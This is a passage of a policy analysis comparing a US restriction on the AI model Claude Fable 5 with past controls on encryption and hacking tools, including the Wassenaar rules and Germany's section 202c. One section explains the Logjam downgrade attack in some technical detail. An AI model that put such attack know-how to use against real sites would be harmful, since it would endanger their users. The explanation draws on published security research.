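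The obvious response for allies is to build their own models, which Woodward and Rogoyski compare to satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China therefore spent tens of billions of dollars between them on their own satellite systems. The comparison suggests that allies will try to become independent, but it is weaker evidence that they will succeed, because a navigation satellite stays useful for many years while a frontier model falls behind within months. The cost of training a frontier model has also grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

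Current plans fall far short of independence. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. The European Union hopes to build four or five centres with about 100,000 processors each, while a single American site, Colossus 2, has about 550,000. In an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, about 70% of national AI projects had at least one foreign partner, usually an American one, so such projects may replace one kind of dependence with another.

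Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that a country take the more modest step of running open-weight models on its own computers for government and essential services, which would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It should also keep copies of the weights, in case the American or Chinese government later restricts their distribution. These models would handle much routine defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, but would not match the best models available to attackers.

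### Whether customers switched after June

Several writers predicted that the June order would drive foreign customers to Chinese, open-weight or domestic models. Woodward and Rogoyski base their prediction on the history of economic coercion, in which countries cut off from a network look for other suppliers. They cite political reactions and national plans, but no count of customers who left.

The apparent signs of such a move that RUSI lists are poor evidence of the order's effect. A group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and the European Commission published a package on technological independence. Projects of this size take months to prepare, so the order may have strengthened the case for them but is very unlikely to have started them. Chile's president had already announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February.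 RUSI also notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, but many people download free models just to try them and may keep paying for Claude or ChatGPT.

Even a clear rise in the use of Chinese models after June would be hard to interpret, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned. Customers might have switched because Kimi K3 was good and they could run it themselves, not because of the US order. A better test would compare American and foreign businesses that had used Fable 5. Both groups lost the model in June and could try Kimi K3 in July, but only the foreign businesses had reason to fear another ban on foreigners. If foreign businesses left Fable 5 at a higher rate, the order would be a likely cause. AI companies have the records to make this comparison, but RUSI notes that they do not publish figures on their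 customers around the world.

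## Earlier controls on encryption and hacking tools

Opponents of restricting AI models often point out that governments have tried to restrict other software and then relented. Saxe cites the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when the US government limited exports of encryption. He also cites Metasploit, a collection of exploits; Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools; and fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd input until it crashes. In each case, he writes, the argument that the technology helps defenders won because it was correct. But he gives no measurements, and an argument can win for other reasons, such as concern about lost sales.

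### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Until 1983, every export of an encryption product needed its own licence from the State Department, which treated encryption as a munition. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) concluded that the controls had two main purposes: to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, which makes eavesdropping harder for intelligence agencies, and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to eavesdrop.

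*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) recounts that in 1992 the government agreed to approve products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times as hard to guess.

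Some customers could get stronger encryption. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and the foreign branches of American firms could generally get licences for their own use. These exceptions resemble today's vetted access to AI models.

Some companies made two versions of a product. Netscape, for example, offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. But a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making two versions cost more and required keeping them compatible. Many companies therefore gave Americans the weak version too. In June, the order against Claude Fable 5 also affected Americans through a rule about foreigners, but for a different reason, which was that Anthropic could not check nationality.

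Diffie and Landau criticise the controls but call them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, both abroad and at home. The controls gave the intelligence agencies some of the delay they wanted, but left everyone else with weaker security.

Several pressures then ended it:

- **Foreign products:** Customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere, such as the Finnish program BestCrypt. Computerwoche also describes how the American company Sun planned to sell a 128-bit product that a Moscow firm had developed.
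- **Published code:** Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated and dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it.
- **Broken keys:** In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *On 40-bit encryption* counts such demonstrations among many reasons for the change.
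- **Cost to business:** Murray (2014), in *On 40-bit encryption*, recalls that the rules made encryption products much more complicated to create and hurt American companies.

The government also faced lawsuits, including *Bernstein*. In 1997 it tried a compromise, allowing exports of encryption with 56-bit keys if companies promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. *On 40-bit encryption* (Bao, 2014) reports that the compromise failed and that the government later dropped the condition. In January 2000 the government substantially relaxed the export rules.

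### How the weak modes outlived the rules

The 1992 deal also set a 512-bit limit on the numbers that two computers use to agree on a key. Websites and browsers therefore included an "export" mode, and many sites kept it for compatibility after the law changed. In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited this mode. FREAK, published in March, affected the RSA method of exchanging keys, and Logjam, published in May, affected the Diffie–Hellman method.

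In Diffie–Hellman, a browser and a website share a large prime number *p* and another number *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends the website the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*. The website does the same with its own secret, *b*. Both can then calculate the same key, but an eavesdropper must first work out *a* or *b*, which takes far too long if *p* is large enough.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains how Logjam gets around this. An attacker on the network between the two computers changes the browser's opening message to a request for export mode. The website sends back a signed reply containing a 512-bit prime, but the signature does not cover the name of the mode, so the attacker can relabel the reply as an ordinary one. The browser accepts the short prime, and the attacker works out the website's secret and can read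 or alter everything that follows.

Most of that calculation depends only on the prime, and two primes accounted for 92% of the vulnerable popular sites. The researchers spent a week preparing for each prime, after which they could recover a secret in about 70 seconds. In March 2015, about 45,000 of the million most popular sites still offered the weak mode, or 8.4% of those that used encryption. An attacker could have targeted these sites, but the figure doesn't measure actual attacks.

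A filter on a hosted AI model is unlikely to leave this kind of damage behind. Thousands of servers with different owners supported export mode, and each owner had to remove it, whereas Anthropic can remove its fallback model from its own service in a day. Code written while programmers have only the weaker model is a closer parallel, because any flaw that the stronger model would have caught remains after the restriction ends.

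### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export each will control. In December 2013 its members added products related to "intrusion software" to the lists, mainly to keep surveillance tools from governments that persecute activists. They defined intrusion software as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections. To meet the definition, it must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal course so that it carries out instructions from outside.

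The members controlled products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code.

However, ordinary security tools use the same techniques, as Bratus, Capelis and colleagues pointed out in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (2014). Microsoft's Detours, for example, interrupts a program's normal course so that programmers can repair or monitor it. Tools that write exploits automatically can help programmers decide which flaws to fix first. Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that secretly sends a user's data elsewhere, since surveillance depends on that. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications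 for security research tools* also warned that export controls could catch products by accident.

The American draft made these worries worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required companies to get a licence to export network penetration-testing products, or their unpublished research on vulnerabilities and exploits, to any country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities. The rule also covered "deemed exports", which meant that a firm in Boston might have needed a licence before an American employee could show a foreign colleague an unpublished exploit.

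The bureau received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said that the rule covered too much, required licences for harmless work and could cripple legitimate research. Bratus (2015) wrote that the rule would directly affect his research. The security blogger addxorrol (2015) feared that the Wassenaar controls would split the public research community and eventually militarise it. RCE Security described a student who could not publish his dissertation in full because the definitions were unclear. The objections were mostly predictions and individual cases, but the bureau abandoned the draft in response.

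The United States renegotiated the controls with the other members, and in December 2017 they agreed on three changes. They limited the control on hacking products to those that generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software. They also exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and products that only provide ordinary software updates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) put the narrower version into American law. Exporters can send most controlled items to most countries without a licence, but they need one for many government users and for most private users in certain countries, including China. Banks, insurers and hospitals in those countries are largely exempt. Exporters also need a licence if they have reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer without the computer owner's permission.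 Software that its makers have published openly is exempt, so a similar rule would not cover an open-source attack framework such as ARTEX.

This version drew only 12 comments. It took effect in March 2022, and the bureau made the last changes that May. According to the Federal Register (2022), one company still objected that it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them. The bureau kept the requirement to stop those governments from getting the tools through intermediaries. It estimated that the paperwork would cost $2,520 a year, based on 170 applications taking about half an hour each. The estimate excludes legal advice and time spent waiting for an answer.

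The Wassenaar case is good evidence that a broad rule on hacking tools can restrict defensive work, and that officials can fix much of the problem by exempting that work. But the United States took more than eight years after the first agreement to bring a rule into force. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) found that cyber weapons are hard to define rigorously. An AI developer using a filter must also distinguish attack from defence, but it can correct a mistake in weeks without seeking agreement from 40 other governments.

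### Germany's law on hacking tools

Germany tried to define hacking tools by their purpose. Section 202c of its criminal code, in force since August 2007, makes it a crime to prepare for certain computer offences by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. The original penalty was a fine or up to a year in prison. The law implements a European convention on cybercrime that exempts authorised testing, but the German text has no explicit exemption.

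Stuckenberg, who advised parliament on the draft, found it illogical to punish preparing an offence when a failed attempt at it was not a crime. The upper house also asked whether the law sufficiently protected well-meaning testers.

Three people complained to Germany's constitutional court. One managed a company that broke into clients' networks with their permission, sometimes using malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. The second was a professor who gave students security tools and knew that a few had misused them. The third was a Linux user who feared that installing the network scanner nmap was now a crime.

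In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to hear the complaints because it interpreted section 202c so narrowly that none of the three complainants was at risk. A program falls under the section only if someone developed or modified it in order to commit these crimes, and if that intention is visible from outside, for example in its design or advertising. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough. Testers may also obtain malicious programs for work that a system's owner has approved, since they are not preparing a crime.

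The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that the law had caused great uncertainty and did little to keep criminals from getting hacking tools online. Security companies and universities still had doubts after the ruling, according to a January 2013 draft text for a Bundestag (2013) inquiry, which recommended evaluating how the rules affected the search for vulnerabilities.

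Under the German court's reasoning, an AI company would not break section 202c merely by offering a general-purpose model that can hack. A chatbot built and advertised for breaking into computers might be illegal, and a user who has a model write a program for a planned theft could also be guilty. The law can therefore punish some misuse without taking the model away from other users.

Bratus (2015) argues in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that defining software by its technical features rather than its uses does not work. The German approach avoids that mistake but requires evidence of intent, which prosecutors often get only after an attack. The company that hosts an AI model has some of this evidence earlier, because it can see what a user asks for.

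### How far the comparisons hold

The four features in the table affect whether a restriction can work and how much damage it does if it was a mistake.

| Feature | Encryption software | Hacking tools | Hosted AI model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users copy it? | Yes | Usually | No, only its answers | Yes |
| Can the supplier watch and withdraw it? | No, once users have a copy | Rarely | Yes, within hours | Only on the supplier's own service |
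| Do foreign substitutes exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes, after some months | Yes |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Owners can remove weak modes, but slowly | Owners can fix flaws but not recover secrets | The supplier can stop further misuse but not reverse earlier attacks | Nobody can recall the copies |

Users of a hosted model never receive the model itself. This is the biggest difference from PGP, which its author could not have taken back. Metasploit and Kali Linux run on the user's own computer, and many people have copies, so Saxe's examples provide little evidence about whether a government can keep people away from a hosted model.

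The comparison is stronger for a hosted model's output. If Fable 5 writes a working exploit, the user can save, share and use it even after Anthropic closes the account. A block is therefore much more useful before the exploit is written than after. To monitor its users, a supplier must also be able to read their requests, a loss of privacy that 1990s encryption was meant to prevent.

Foreign substitutes helped defeat the encryption controls, and they limit a restriction on a hosted model in much the same way. But delaying the spread of hacking ability gives defenders time to fix flaws, whereas the encryption controls delayed a technology that mostly protects people and left ordinary messages easier to read in the meantime.

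That difference makes the crypto wars weaker evidence that openness always helps defenders. Strong encryption protects its user directly, whereas a model that finds flaws protects people only if somebody fixes those flaws. Metasploit is a better comparison because security testers and attackers can use it to run the same exploits. Saxe may be right that Metasploit has helped defenders more than attackers, but its continued legality does not prove that.

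The encryption controls also support part of the government's case. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. In the 1990s, Washington applied them to ordinary commercial products, and companies changed those products in response. This precedent doesn't settle whether access to a hosted model is an export, because customers then received the software itself.

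An open-weight model is as hard to control as PGP was. A government could still forbid companies in its jurisdiction to run the model for customers, but attackers could rent servers elsewhere. American companies found a similar way around the encryption rules. In 1997 the encryption company RSA bought a Japanese firm as a subsidiary that those rules did not cover.
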